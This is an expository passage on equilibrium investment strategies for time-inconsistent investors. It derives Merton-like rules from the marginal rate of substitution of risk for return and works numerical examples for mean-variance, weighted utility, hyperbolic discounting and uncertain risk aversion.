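Write g_v and g_y for the slopes of g in v and y. By the chain rule, the value of the strategy to the self at t changes by

[ g_v (k² − a²) + g_y λ(k − a) ] ε.

The plan is an equilibrium if this bracket is never positive, whatever k may be. It equals zero at k = a, so a must be the exposure that maximises g_v k² + g_y λk. If g_v is negative, this is a parabola that opens downwards, with its peak at k = −g_y λ/(2g_v). The equilibrium exposure is therefore

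a(t) = h(t, v(t), y(t)) λ(t), where h = −g_y/(2g_v).

Liang and colleagues prove that a deterministic strategy is an equilibrium if and only if it satisfies this equation at every date, provided that g has continuous slopes and g_v is negative everywhere. Expected growth is exp(y), so raising v at a fixed y spreads out the investor's final wealth without changing its mean, and g_v < 0 means that she dislikes this. If she liked it, the parabola would open upwards and she could always gain by taking a more extreme position, so no deterministic equilibrium would exist.

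With a at its equilibrium value, the bracket simplifies to g_v (k − a)², which gives the loss from a deviation. For the CRRA investor with γ = 4 in the example market (μ = 6%, σ = 20%, λ = 0.3, T = 20 years), g_v is −2g and the equilibrium exposure is 0.075. Doubling that exposure for a short time lowers her certainty equivalent at a rate of 2 × 0.075² ≈ 1.1% per year. Investing in the stock at the equilibrium exposure raises it at the same rate, so twice Merton's share is worth no more to her than cash.

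### The tangency

The formula has a familiar economic reading, which Liang and colleagues do not mention in the paper on the integral equation. It comes from a companion paper. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic portfolio selection under generalized disappointment aversion*, define the marginal rate of substitution of risk for return as

MRS = −g_v/g_y.

This is the additional remaining reward that the investor must receive to accept one more unit of remaining variance. In a diagram with v on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, it is the slope of her indifference curve. Since h = 1/(2 MRS), the equilibrium condition becomes

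a(t) = λ(t)/(2 MRS), or equivalently MRS = λ(t)/(2a(t)).

The right-hand side of the second version is the market's rate of exchange between reward and variance. If the investor raises her exposure slightly above a for a moment, her reward grows at the rate λ and her variance at the rate 2a, so she gains λ/(2a) in reward for each extra unit of variance. In equilibrium this equals the reward she requires for that unit. A consumer likewise equates her own rate of exchange between two goods with their price ratio. The market rate the investor faces, however, depends on her own exposure and falls as she takes more risk.

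For one stock, division by σ gives the share

π(t) = (μ − r)/(σ² · 2 MRS),

which is Merton's rule with 2 MRS in the place of γ. The natural name for 2 MRS is effective risk aversion. For CRRA utility, g = exp(y − γv/2) has slopes g_y = g and g_v = −γg/2. The MRS is γ/2 and the effective risk aversion is γ, as it should be. The CRRA investor's indifference curves are parallel straight lines with slope γ/2, so her effective risk aversion is the same whatever risks lie ahead. For most other preferences the curves bend, and the investor acts like a Merton investor whose γ changes with the amount of risk and reward still to come. Liang and colleagues accordingly call their equilibrium "Merton-like". When preferences are smooth near v = 0, her effective risk aversion approaches a definite limit as T draws near, because v and y both shrink to zero.

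With several stocks, a is a multiple of the vector λ. Two investors with different preferences of this kind therefore hold the same mix of stocks and differ only in how much they hold. Merton proved this for expected utility, but for deterministic equilibria it holds without expected utility.

The MRS does not change if one replaces g by an increasing function of g, because both slopes are multiplied by the same factor. It is therefore the same whether one measures the investor's welfare as a certainty equivalent or on another scale that ranks distributions the same way.

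The tangency condition also shows where the selves disagree. If today's self could fix the exposure for every future date, she would compare reward with variance over the whole horizon and use today's MRS, at v(0) and y(0), for all dates. In equilibrium, the self at date t instead uses the MRS at v(t) and y(t). If the indifference curves bend, each self therefore trades off risk and reward at a different rate, but if they are parallel straight lines, the MRS is the same at every date and the selves agree.

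### Solving backwards from the terminal date

Although a(t) = hλ looks like an explicit formula, v(t) and y(t) are integrals of the exposures that all later selves will choose. The unknown function a appears on both sides, and this makes it an integral equation. It nevertheless has a natural starting point. At T no risk or reward remains, so v and y are both zero and the last self's exposure is simply h(T, 0, 0)λ(T). Once her exposure is known, one can add its small contributions to v and y, compute h again, and move to the self just before her. In differential form, the procedure is

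v′(t) = −a(t)², y′(t) = −a(t)λ(t), with v(T) = y(T) = 0.

This is backward induction with very short periods. Each self needs to know only two totals about later selves, whereas in a general discrete-time problem the number of cases to track can grow exponentially with the number of periods.

The equation might have more than one solution, or the solution might become infinite before the calculation reaches date 0. Liang and colleagues show that there is at most one solution if h is locally Lipschitz in y and √v, which means that within any bounded range, a change in either moves h by at most a fixed multiple of that change. They use √v, the standard deviation of log growth, because under some preferences the effect of a small risk is proportional to its standard deviation, not its variance. Without this condition, uniqueness can fail. In *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion*,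 Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) found preferences with infinitely many deterministic equilibria.

Solutions cannot become infinite if h is also bounded, because the exposure then stays below a fixed multiple of λ. The proof starts with a short interval before T. If the interval is short enough, each self's best responses to any two guesses for the exposure are at most half as far apart as the guesses, so repeated responses converge on a single solution. The same argument then applies to the next interval back, and so on. It could fail only at a date when v becomes infinite, which the bound on h rules out.

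The theorem requires only weak assumptions about the market. The coefficients may jump on known dates, and the integral of λ² over the horizon only has to be finite. But the theorem establishes uniqueness only among deterministic strategies, so another equilibrium could exist in which the investor's shares depend on her wealth or on past prices.

### Limits on the portfolio

Many investors are not allowed to borrow or sell short. Liang and colleagues allow any closed, convex set of permitted portfolios that includes holding only the safe asset. The deviating self still maximizes g_v k² + g_y λk, but only over permitted exposures. Since this expression equals a constant minus |g_v| times the squared distance between k and hλ, she chooses the permitted exposure closest to hλ. The equilibrium exposure is therefore the projection of hλ onto the set of permitted exposures.

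With one stock, this means stopping at the limit. If hλ corresponds to a share of 150% and borrowing is forbidden, she holds 100%. With several stocks, the distance is measured between exposures, not shares, so it takes correlations into account. If an investor would like to sell one stock short but may not, the best permitted portfolio usually requires her to change her holdings of related stocks as well as set that one to zero.

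If the permitted set is bounded, as it is when the investor may neither borrow nor sell short, exposures cannot become infinite. A unique deterministic equilibrium then exists even if h is unbounded, provided that h is locally Lipschitz.

A portfolio limit can affect an investor long before she reaches it. If her later selves cannot take as much risk as they would like, v and y are smaller today, which changes today's MRS. Under CRRA utility the MRS is constant, so this effect is absent.

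### A clock that runs on opportunity

The calculation becomes simpler for scale-invariant preferences, under which multiplying every outcome by the same factor multiplies the certainty equivalent by that factor. Raising y by some amount at a fixed v scales up the whole distribution of growth, so g must have the form exp(y)φ(v). The exponential then cancels from the MRS, which leaves h as a function of v alone. Every indifference curve is a vertical shift of every other. The two equations reduce to one:

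v′(t) = −λ(t)² h(v(t))², v(T) = 0.

Cheng and colleagues solve it by separating the variables. Divide both sides by h(v)² and integrate from t to T, using the two functions

H(v) = ∫₀ᵛ dx/h(x)² and Λ(t) = ∫ₜᵀ λ(s)² ds.

The result is H(v(t)) = Λ(t), so v(t) = H⁻¹(Λ(t)) and the exposure is

a(t) = h(H⁻¹(Λ(t))) λ(t).

The function Λ measures the remaining time by the investment opportunities it contains rather than in years. In the example market λ² is 0.09, so each year counts for 0.09 and the whole twenty years for 1.8. An investor with 45 years to go in a market with λ = 0.2 also has Λ = 1.8, and with the same preferences she has the same effective risk aversion.

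Cheng and colleagues point out that this formula separates the influences on the portfolio. The current market price of risk, λ(t), multiplies the exposure directly, while future opportunities enter only through Λ(t) and preferences only through h and H. A Merton investor is "myopic" in that she looks only at λ(t). An investor for whom h depends on v also needs to know her future opportunities, even though none of them will surprise her.

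The solution exists only if H can reach Λ(0). Suppose h(v) = 1 + v, which can occur when an investor is unsure of her risk aversion. Then H(v) = v/(1 + v), which never reaches 1, and the exposure is λ/(1 − Λ(t)). Each self takes more risk because her later selves take so much, and if the horizon is long enough, the exposure becomes infinite when Λ(t) = 1, about eleven years before T in the example market. A ban on borrowing would keep the exposure finite.

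The clock also works for preferences that are not scale-invariant, as long as h depends on v and y but not on the date, and the investor faces no portfolio limits. Measured on the clock, v grows at the rate h² and y at the rate h as one moves back from T. Dividing one by the other gives

dy/dv = 1/h = 2 MRS.

This equation depends on the investor's preferences and not on the market. In the diagram of v and y, it is a single curve that starts at the origin. The market determines only how far along this curve she is at a given date.

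Along the curve, each unit of variance brings a reward of twice the MRS, but the investor would have accepted it for a reward equal to the MRS. Half of the reward compensates her for risk, and the other half is gain. For the Merton investor with γ = 4, the remaining reward at the start is 0.45 and the deduction for risk is 0.225. An equilibrium of this kind is therefore better than cash for every self who still has risk ahead of her, a guarantee that the naive mean-variance investor did not have. This does not mean that the equilibrium is close to the best plan available today.

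### Worked example: mean-variance preferences scaled by wealth

Björk, Murgoci and Zhou (2014), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization with State-Dependent Risk Aversion*, considered the equilibrium that Basak and Chabakauri had found for the mean-variance criterion economically unreasonable, because the investor puts the same number of dollars into stock whether she owns 100 dollars or 100 million. In a one-period model, one can avoid this by choosing an aversion to variance that suits her wealth, but over many periods her wealth changes and the aversion chosen at the start no longer suits it.

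They therefore let the aversion to variance depend on current wealth and set it to γ/W(t). One reason is a matter of units. Expected wealth is in dollars and variance in squared dollars, so the coefficient that converts one into the other should be in units of one over dollars. The other reason is that the original one-period theory applied the criterion to returns, not to wealth. Dividing by current wealth gives the criterion

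J(t) = Eₜ[W(T)/W(t)] − (γ/2) Varₜ[W(T)/W(t)].

This criterion is time-inconsistent because the variance still contains the square of an expectation and because the wealth W(t) against which the investor measures growth now changes from one self to the next. The second reason alone would be enough. Liang and colleagues note in the paper on disappointment aversion that even an investor who maximises the expected utility of growth is time-inconsistent unless her utility is CRRA.

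For lognormal growth, the mean is exp(y) and the variance is exp(2y)(exp(v) − 1), so

g = e^y − (γ/2) e^(2y) (e^v − 1).

The slopes are g_y = e^y − γe^(2y)(e^v − 1) and g_v = −(γ/2)e^(2y+v). Their ratio gives

h = e^(−v) (1 + e^(−y)/γ) − 1.

At T, where v = y = 0, h equals 1/γ, and the investor behaves like a Merton investor with relative risk aversion γ. Both y and v are larger at longer horizons, which makes h smaller and the investor appear more risk-averse. In the example below, the two contribute about equally. The effect of y comes from expected growth. The investor's tolerance for dollar risk depends on her current wealth, but over a long horizon she expects to become much richer, so a given percentage risk to her final wealth is a large dollar risk compared with what she owns today. The effect of v comes mostly from the risks that her later selves will take. Growth today increases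 the amounts they put at risk, and the larger variance penalty cancels part of the benefit of any extra reward.

Because h depends on y as well as v, these preferences are not scale-invariant in the sense above, and both equations are needed. With γ = 3 in the example market, the last self has h = 1/3, an exposure of 0.1 and half her wealth in stock. If she kept this exposure for the whole final year, the year would contribute 0.01 to v and 0.03 to y. These totals lower h to 0.310 at the start of that year, which gives a stock share of 46.5%. Repeating the calculation with much shorter steps gives 46.7%, and continuing back to date 0 gives the whole strategy.

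| Years to go | Remaining variance v | Remaining reward y | Effective risk aversion | Share in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.371 | 7.5 | 20.0% |
| 15 | 0.072 | 0.305 | 6.3 | 23.8% |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.227 | 5.2 | 29.1% |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.129 | 4.1 | 36.9% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 3.2 | 46.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 50.0% |

As Björk and colleagues wanted, the share does not depend on wealth, but it depends strongly on the horizon. They found the same pattern in a market with an expected return of 12%, an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 20%. With γ = 3, the share in their plot rises from about 20% to 67% over a ten-year horizon. The positive interest rate strengthens the effect because it makes final wealth even larger relative to current wealth. Retirement funds usually do the opposite and reduce their stock holdings as retirement approaches.

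For this investor, using Merton's constant share with the same γ would be a serious mistake. Holding 50% for twenty years turns 100 into an expected 182, but with a standard deviation of 86, so it is worth only 72 under the investor's criterion, less than cash. The equilibrium strategy has a lower expected value of 145 and a lower standard deviation of 42, and is worth 118. The two investors agree only near the end, when hardly any risk remains.

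If today's self could bind her later selves to any deterministic plan, she would use today's MRS throughout and choose a constant share of 26.4%, which is worth 121. In equilibrium she starts with only 20%, because she knows that her later selves will take more risk than she would like and compensates by taking less herself.

A limit on the portfolio can therefore benefit her. Suppose a rule forbids holding more than 30% in stock. Without the rule, the share exceeds 30% during roughly the last nine years. With it, her later selves take less risk, so today's self reduces her own holding less to allow for that risk, and her share today rises from 20% to 23.3%. The share then reaches the limit about fourteen years before the end. Judged from today, the equilibrium with the cap is worth 120.6, so even this crude rule recovers most of what she loses by being unable to commit. The same cap would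 only harm a Merton investor with γ = 3, whose preferences are time-consistent.

The general existence theorem does not cover this case directly, because h grows without limit as y becomes very negative. Liang and colleagues show that y is bounded below along any solution. A standard inequality gives −v − y ≤ Λ(0)/4 for any exposures, which keeps h below e^0.45/3, or about 0.52, in the example market. One can therefore cap h at a level the solution never reaches, apply the theorem to the capped version, and conclude that exactly one deterministic equilibrium exists.

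Björk and colleagues had already proved existence and uniqueness for constant market coefficients, with a method that also serves as an algorithm. They start by guessing that every self holds 100% in stock, compute each self's best response, and repeat with those responses as the next guess. The error shrinks faster than any fixed percentage per round. Liang and colleagues extend the result to coefficients that change over time, even abruptly, and to investors who face portfolio limits.

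The first round of this algorithm also exposes a weakness of the criterion. If a self with twenty years to go expected all later selves to hold 100% in stock, her best response would be to short stock worth 76% of her wealth, deliberately giving up expected wealth. When later selves take that much risk, any growth today adds more to the penalty for variance than to the mean. Her indifference curve in the diagram no longer slopes upwards, so it no longer gives a required reward for risk. This does not happen in equilibrium, where h stays positive at every date and the share never falls to zero. Still, it shows that a mean-variance investor dislikes large gains as well as large losses, even when her aversion to variance is scaled by her wealth.

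The original definition of this equilibrium also needs to be modified, as He and Jiang pointed out. Björk and colleagues describe strategies in dollars, so a self who deviates holds a fixed dollar amount for a short time. Her wealth could then fall below zero, where a risk aversion of γ/W(t) makes no sense. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by letting selves deviate in shares of wealth, which keeps wealth positive, and the solution is the same.

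## When the equilibrium is exactly Merton's rule

With the mean-variance criterion scaled by wealth, effective risk aversion was 3 at the terminal date and 7.5 with twenty years to go. Some other criteria that violate expected utility keep effective risk aversion constant, and a sophisticated investor with one of them holds exactly the portfolio that Merton's rule prescribes. The slope of the investor's indifference curves along a single straight line is enough to identify these criteria. The derivation here starts from Liang and colleagues' equilibrium equation, a = hλ, where h = 1/(2 MRS).

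### A test along one line

Suppose that every self follows Merton's rule with risk aversion γ, so that the exposure is λ(t)/γ at every date. With Λ(t) again standing for the integral of λ² from t to T, the two remaining totals are

v(t) = Λ(t)/γ² and y(t) = Λ(t)/γ.

Hence y = γv at every date. In the diagram of v and y, longer horizons lie further out on a ray from the origin with slope γ. The strategy satisfies the equilibrium equation if and only if

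h = 1/γ, or equivalently MRS = γ/2,

at every point of the ray that the investor passes. If h is also locally Lipschitz, the uniqueness theorem of Liang and colleagues rules out any other deterministic equilibrium. The wealth-scaled criterion passes the test only at the origin.

The test restricts the indifference curves only on the ray, but their shape elsewhere can matter when the portfolio is constrained. If a borrowing ban holds the investor's exposure below λ/γ, her reward per unit of variance exceeds γ, and her position lies above the ray. An investor whose MRS is γ/2 on the ray but not elsewhere would then behave differently from a CRRA investor under the same ban.

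For scale-invariant preferences this complication disappears, because h depends on v alone. If it equals 1/γ on the ray, it equals 1/γ at every y for the same values of v. The certainty equivalent per dollar has the form exp(y)φ(v), so the MRS is −φ′/φ. Setting this equal to γ/2, with φ(0) = 1 because sure wealth is worth its face value, gives

CE = exp(y − γv/2).

This is the CRRA formula. A scale-invariant investor therefore follows Merton's rule in equilibrium exactly when she values lognormal wealth growth as a CRRA investor does, at least for risks as large as those she will face. Her attitude to other kinds of risk does not matter, because a deterministic strategy in this market always produces lognormal wealth.

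Expected CRRA utility passes the test by construction. The more interesting cases are criteria that match CRRA utility for lognormal wealth but differ from it for other prospects.

### The mean and variance of log returns

Among the preferences to which their theorem applies, Liang and colleagues list a mean-variance criterion for log returns that Dai, Jin, Kou and Xu published in 2021. Writing R for gross wealth growth, the investor maximises

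E[log R] − (κ/2) Var[log R].

For lognormal growth, log R has mean y − v/2 and variance v, so the criterion equals y − (1 + κ)v/2. Effective risk aversion is therefore 1 + κ at every date. With no penalty on variance (κ = 0), the investor has log utility, whose risk aversion is 1. With κ = 3 in the running example (μ = 6%, σ = 20%, r = 0, T = 20 years), she holds 37.5% in stock throughout, as does the CRRA investor with γ = 4.

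She is nevertheless time-inconsistent. As with dollar variance, today's self would like later selves to sell after gains and buy after losses. If she could bind them to a plan, she could choose final wealth separately for each path the stock might take, because she can trade continuously in this market. The plan just can't cost more than she owns. Raising final wealth by 1% in one outcome is worth 1 − κ(log R − E[log R]) to her, per unit of probability, and the best plan makes this value proportional to the cost of the extra 1%. Solved numerically, this plan starts with about 53% in stock. For an initial 100, its certainty equivalent is about 132, compared with 125 for the equilibrium.

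The naive investor also begins with 53%, and her share declines to 37.5% as the horizon shortens. Because the share depends only on time, her wealth is lognormal too, and she ranks lognormal wealth distributions as a CRRA investor with γ = 4 would. Her strategy is therefore worse by her own criterion than Merton's constant 37.5% at every date before the end. Every self agrees that Merton's rule is the best of the plans in which the share depends only on time, so all the benefit of precommitment comes from reacting to prices.

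### Weighted power utility

The second example comes from *Dynamic portfolio selection for nonlinear law-dependent preferences*, in which Liang and colleagues study an investor who gives each outcome a weight that depends on how good it is. For risky wealth X her certainty equivalent is

CE = (E[X^(1−ρ+c)] / E[X^c])^(1/(1−ρ)).

With c = 0 this is CRRA utility with risk aversion ρ. When c is negative, the weight X^c is larger for bad outcomes than for good ones. The denominator makes the weights add up to one and makes the criterion nonlinear in probabilities. Liang and colleagues allow −1 < c ≤ 0 and c ≤ ρ < c + 1.

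For lognormal wealth growth, the weights have a very simple effect. Reweighting a normal distribution of log growth by an exponential factor shifts its mean and leaves its variance alone, and here the shift is cv. The investor therefore evaluates growth as a CRRA investor with risk aversion ρ would if its average logarithm were lower by |c|v. Her certainty equivalent is

CE = exp(y − ρv/2 + cv) = exp(y − (ρ − 2c)v/2).

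Effective risk aversion is the constant ρ − 2c, and she follows Merton's rule with that number in place of γ. With ρ = 0.2 and c = −0.75, for example, it is 1.7. Only 0.2 of this comes from the curvature of her utility function, and the other 1.5 comes from the extra weight on bad outcomes. Her portfolio gives no clue to the split. (The result depends on deterministic market coefficients. When they move at random, wealth is in general no longer lognormal and the weights can do more than shift a mean.)

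Liang and colleagues define this family with a parameter range that keeps ρ − 2c below 2, so it covers only fairly bold investors. In the example market, all of them would hold more than 75% in stock.

### Why mean-variance in dollars matches CARA

The plain mean-variance investor in the earlier example held the same 37.5 dollars in stock as a CARA investor with η = 0.04. The reason is the same as for shares of wealth, except that the distributions are normal instead of lognormal. If the dollar holding depends only on time, final wealth is normal, and the CARA certainty equivalent of normal wealth is the mean-variance criterion. The two investors therefore rank all such holdings identically and have the same deterministic equilibrium. A positive interest rate scales both holdings by the same factor, so they stay equal.

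The CARA and mean-variance investors no longer agree once wealth is not normal. Suppose each has a sure 100 and is offered a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning another 100. The CARA investor accepts, since a chance of more money with no chance of less always raises expected utility. For the mean-variance investor, the ticket raises mean wealth by 1 and the variance by 99. The variance penalty is 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, so she would be worse off by 0.98 and would refuse the ticket.

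### Removing the penalty on large gains

In 2009, Maccheroni, Marinacci, Rustichini and Taboga proposed a repair called monotone mean-variance. In effect, the investor ignores any wealth above a cap and applies the ordinary mean-variance criterion to the rest. The cap lies 1/γ above the mean of her capped wealth. With γ = 0.04, 1/γ is 25 dollars. The cap for the lottery ticket is then about 125 dollars, and the ticket is worth 13 cents to her instead of minus 98.

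Wang, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences*, worked out the equilibrium for this criterion. They note that the repair often makes no difference to the best precommitted plan. In the example market, this is because the precommitted mean-variance investor aims at a target equal to the cap, which her wealth approaches but never passes. She therefore has no wealth above the cap to ignore. A sophisticated investor has no such target, and her final wealth is often above the cap.

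In equilibrium the monotone investor holds the ordinary mean-variance amount multiplied by a factor β(t), which is greater than 1 before T and falls to 1 at T. The MRS condition explains the factor. A little more variance hurts her only in outcomes below the cap, so her effective aversion to variance is γ times the probability of finishing below it, and β is one divided by that probability. Near T the cap is many standard deviations away, so she almost certainly finishes below it. With a long horizon, a substantial part of the distribution lies above the cap. Solving Wang and colleagues' equation for the running example, with γ = 0.04, gives the following holdings.

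| Years to go | Probability of ending below the cap | Mean-variance holding | Monotone mean-variance holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 37.5 | 59 |
| 10 | 80% | 37.5 | 47 |
| 5 | 92% | 37.5 | 41 |
| 0 | 100% | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The match with CARA therefore depends on the mean-variance investor's dislike of large gains, which most people would call a defect. Without this dislike, she invests over 50% more at the start. Wang and colleagues also study a stricter version in which gains above the cap still have some value. The more value they have, the larger β becomes. In a 25-year example calibrated to the S&P 500 from 1990 to 2025, investors who value such gains highly borrow heavily early on and then reduce their stock holdings quickly.

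Their results on strong equilibria, which require every sufficiently short deviation to cause an actual loss, assume constant market coefficients and depend on how one defines a deviation. In the open-loop version, the deviating self adds a fixed amount to the planned holding for a short time, and she always loses. In the closed-loop version, she replaces the planned holding with a fixed amount, and Wang and colleagues prove that she loses if the interest rate exceeds |β′|/β, the proportional rate at which β falls.

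This condition holds when the equilibrium dollar holding rises over time, since interest pushes it up and the decline in β pushes it down. If the holding is falling, as it is throughout the table, a self can gain slightly by keeping today's amount fixed instead of reducing it as planned. She is a little less averse to variance than the selves who come just after her, so she thinks they sell too soon. The gain shrinks with the cube of the interval's length, so it is a weak reason to reject the strategy.

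### Discounting that changes over time

In Ekeland and Pirvu's model, time inconsistency comes only from discounting, and preferences over risk still follow expected utility. *Time consistent portfolio management* (Ekeland, Mbodji and Pirvu, 2010) gives the example of a person who prefers two oranges in 21 days to one in 20 days, but one orange now to two tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can describe such a person. It multiplies utility after a delay t by (1 + k₁t)^(−k₂/k₁), where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants.

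If the investor cares only about wealth at T, discounting does not make her plans inconsistent, because the discount factor multiplies her whole objective by one number and leaves her ranking of plans unchanged. The inconsistency arises when she also consumes before T, because each self then weighs early against late consumption differently.

With CRRA utility, even this disagreement does not affect her stock share. In equilibrium, the fraction of wealth that each later self consumes does not depend on how rich she is, so 1% more wealth today means 1% more consumption at every later date. If investing for a short time multiplies wealth by R, it multiplies the value of all later consumption by R^(1−γ). The discount weights affect the size of that value but not the factor R^(1−γ), so the best exposure is still λ/γ.

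In symbols, the value of having wealth x at date t is V = A(t)x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and the stock share is

π = −(λ/σ) · V_x/(x V_xx) = λ/(γσ),

where the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to wealth. All the effects of discounting are in A(t), which cancels. The same holds for the two equilibria that Ekeland and Pirvu found with an infinite horizon: they differ in the consumption rate but have the same share in stock.

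Ekeland and colleagues extend the result to general discount functions, a finite horizon, a known stream of income and life insurance. The investor puts Merton's fraction of total wealth into stock, where total wealth includes the present value of future income. They call it "somehow surprising" that this amount is the same as with exponential discounting. They attribute the match to the stock's constant return and volatility, and conjecture that random volatility would change it.

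Hyperbolic discounting changes consumption but not the stock share. Ekeland and colleagues give an example without income or insurance, in which the stock has an expected return of 12% and a volatility of 20%, the interest rate is 5%, risk aversion is 2 and the horizon is four years. Merton's rule gives a stock share of 87.5% under either kind of discounting. The consumption rate first rises and then falls under hyperbolic discounting, while under exponential discounting it either rises throughout or falls throughout. Ekeland and colleagues connect the hump to household data, in which consumption grows until around age 60 and then declines, but they admit that a drop in income might also explain the data.

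This result requires CRRA utility with the same γ for consumption and final wealth. *Time consistent portfolio strategies for a general utility function* (Mbodji, 2026) shows that for a broad class of utility functions, the equilibrium equals the optimal strategy of an investor with an adjusted discount rate. This rate is an average of the rates for different delays, weighted by marginal utility, and it generally depends on the investor's wealth as well as the date. Under CRRA utility, wealth cancels out of the average, V is a power of wealth, and the share held in stock is Merton's. With a mixture of two power functions, which Mbodji's theorem also covers, risk aversion varies with wealth, so discounting can affect the share held in stock by changing how fast the investor spends.

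### One portfolio, three kinds of investor

Holding Merton's share for decades does not show that an investor maximises expected utility. In the example market, three different investors all hold 88% in stock at every date: one with CRRA utility and γ = 1.7, one with weighted power utility, ρ = 0.2 and c = −0.75, and one who judges portfolios by the mean and variance of log returns, with κ = 0.7. If the expected return or the volatility changed along a known path, all three would adjust their portfolios in the same way.

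All three can now be offered Allais's lotteries. The lowest prize has to be 5 million francs instead of nothing, because they would consider any chance of ending up with nothing as bad as certain ruin.

- A: 100 for certain.
- B: 500 with probability 10%, 100 with probability 89%, 5 with probability 1%.
- C: 100 with probability 11%, otherwise 5.
- D: 500 with probability 10%, otherwise 5.

The table gives each investor's certainty equivalents, taking the prize to be her entire wealth.

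| Investor | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRRA utility | 100 | 99.5 | 5.780 | 5.776 | A and C |
| Weighted power utility | 100 | 99.1 | 5.818 | 5.863 | A and D |
| Mean and variance of log returns | 100 | 101.5 | 5.111 | 4.063 | B and C |

An expected-utility maximiser may choose A and C, or B and D. The weighted-utility investor makes Allais's own choices. The log-return investor violates the independence axiom in the opposite direction. She also values D at less than 5 million, although D never pays less than that, because she is so averse to variance that a chance of 500 million makes her worse off.

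These lotteries separate the investors because their outcomes are far from lognormal. Options on the stock could also separate them, as could a device that binds later selves. The log-return investor would pay something to make her later selves sell after gains, whereas the CRRA investor would pay nothing for such a device. Log utility with a symmetric distortion of probabilities also leads to Merton's rule, with γ = 1. A financial adviser who infers γ = 1.7 from a client's portfolio can safely use it to choose her stock share in a similar market, but it would be much less safe to use it to choose her insurance, where a small chance of a large loss matters most.

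## Uncertain risk aversion

An investor may not know whether her relative risk aversion γ is 2 or 6. In the example market (μ = 6%, σ = 20%, r = 0, T = 20 years), Merton's rule gives her a stock share of 75% if γ is 2 and 25% if γ is 6. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (Desmettre and Steffensen, 2023) includes this uncertainty in the investor's preferences by treating her relative risk aversion as a random variable R. For each possible value of R, she computes the certainty equivalent of her final wealth under CRRA utility. She then averages these certainty equivalents, weighting each by the probability of that value of R.

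Suppose that R is equally likely to be 2 or 6 and that the investor keeps 37.5% of her wealth in stock for twenty years. With an initial wealth of 100, the prospect is worth 140.1 to her if R = 2 and 111.9 if R = 6, so she values it at the average, 126.0.

In this model R never changes, and the investor learns nothing more about it before the terminal date. That is a strong assumption, because if she could learn R at the start and hold 75% or 25% accordingly, the average certainty equivalent would rise to 136.5. The same criterion suits an adviser who knows a client only roughly, or a fund that invests for many people at once. Balter and Schweizer (2021), in *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents*, mainly study the fund case and mention automated advisers and people unsure of their own preferences as further applications.

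### Why she averages amounts of money

Averaging the utilities instead would make the result depend on the units in which the investor counts her wealth. For R = 2 and R = 6, the utility functions are −1/x and −1/(5x⁵), and their marginal utilities are x⁻² and x⁻⁶. If she owns $100,000 and counts in thousands, x is 100 and the second marginal utility is a hundred million times smaller than the first. The average utility then behaves almost exactly like the utility for R = 2, and she holds 75% in stock. If she counts in millions, x is 0.1, the second marginal utility is ten thousand times larger than the first, and she holds close to 25%.

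Choices under risk determine a utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. The utility function for each possible R therefore has an arbitrary scale, and an average of utilities depends on those scales. Balter and Schweizer point out that certainty equivalents don't have this problem. They are all in the same currency, and one can find them by asking people the right questions with real money at stake.

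Averaging certainty equivalents, however, makes the investor time-inconsistent, because the average is not linear in probabilities. If she averaged utility functions instead, the result would itself be a utility function, so she would maximise expected utility and keep to her plans.

The conflict shows up in what an extra dollar in one particular outcome is worth to today's self. Write C₂ and C₆ for the two certainty equivalents of her plan. Per unit of probability, the dollar is worth

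½ (C₂/W)² + ½ (C₆/W)⁶

if final wealth in that outcome is W. When W is low, the second term is much the larger, and she weighs outcomes as an investor with R = 6 would. When W is high, the first term takes over. Today's self would therefore like later selves to hold more stock after gains and less after losses, which is the opposite of what the mean-variance investor wanted. A later self doesn't share this wish. She computes both certainty equivalents afresh from her current wealth, and since they are proportional to that wealth, past gains and losses do not affect her attitude to risk.

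When risk aversion is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the best precommitted plan, found numerically, starts with about 44% in stock and then varies between 25% and 75%. This plan is worth about 128 today, compared with 126.1 for the equilibrium, which ignores past prices. This investor therefore loses much less from being unable to commit than the mean-variance investor did.

### Effective risk aversion as a weighted average

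For a share that depends only on time, the certainty equivalent per dollar is exp(y − Rv/2) for each value of R. Averaging over R gives

g = e^y E[e^(−Rv/2)].

The slopes are g_y = g and g_v = −½ e^y E[R e^(−Rv/2)]. In the equilibrium condition h = −g_y/(2g_v) the factor e^y cancels, leaving

h(v) = E[e^(−Rv/2)] / E[R e^(−Rv/2)].

Effective risk aversion, 1/h, is an average of the possible values of R, with each value weighted by its probability times e^(−Rv/2), or equivalently by its probability times its certainty equivalent. When little risk remains, v is close to zero, the certainty equivalents are nearly equal, and the average is close to E[R]. When a lot of risk remains, high values of R have small certainty equivalents. A further 1% loss on a small certainty equivalent is a small dollar amount, so high values of R have less influence on the average certainty equivalent.

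Effective risk aversion therefore equals E[R] at the terminal date and falls as the horizon lengthens. Its slope with respect to v is minus half the variance of R, computed with the same weights. With a constant market price of risk, the stock share must then decline as T approaches, unless R is certain. Desmettre and Steffensen found this decline in a numerical example and supported it with a theoretical discussion.

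For the investor whose R is 2 or 6 with even odds, the formula simplifies to

1/h(v) = 4 − 2 tanh v,

where tanh v is close to v for small v and approaches 1 for large v. With twenty years to go, v is 0.119 and effective risk aversion is 3.76, which gives a stock share of 39.9%. An investor with an exponentially distributed R with the same mean of 4 is much less sure of herself. Her R has a standard deviation of 4, and there is nearly a 12% chance that it lies below 0.5. The averages are easy to compute in this case, and they give h(v) = (1 + 2v)/4. On the clock Λ(t), the integral of λ² over the time left, Cheng and colleagues' closed form becomes

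a(t) = λ/(4 − Λ(t)/2).

In the example market her effective risk aversion is therefore 4 minus 0.045 for each year left.

| Years to go | R = 4 for certain | R = 2 or 6, even odds | R exponential, mean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 37.5% | 42.9% | 68.2% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 39.9% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 37.5% | 38.6% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 38.0% | 39.7% |
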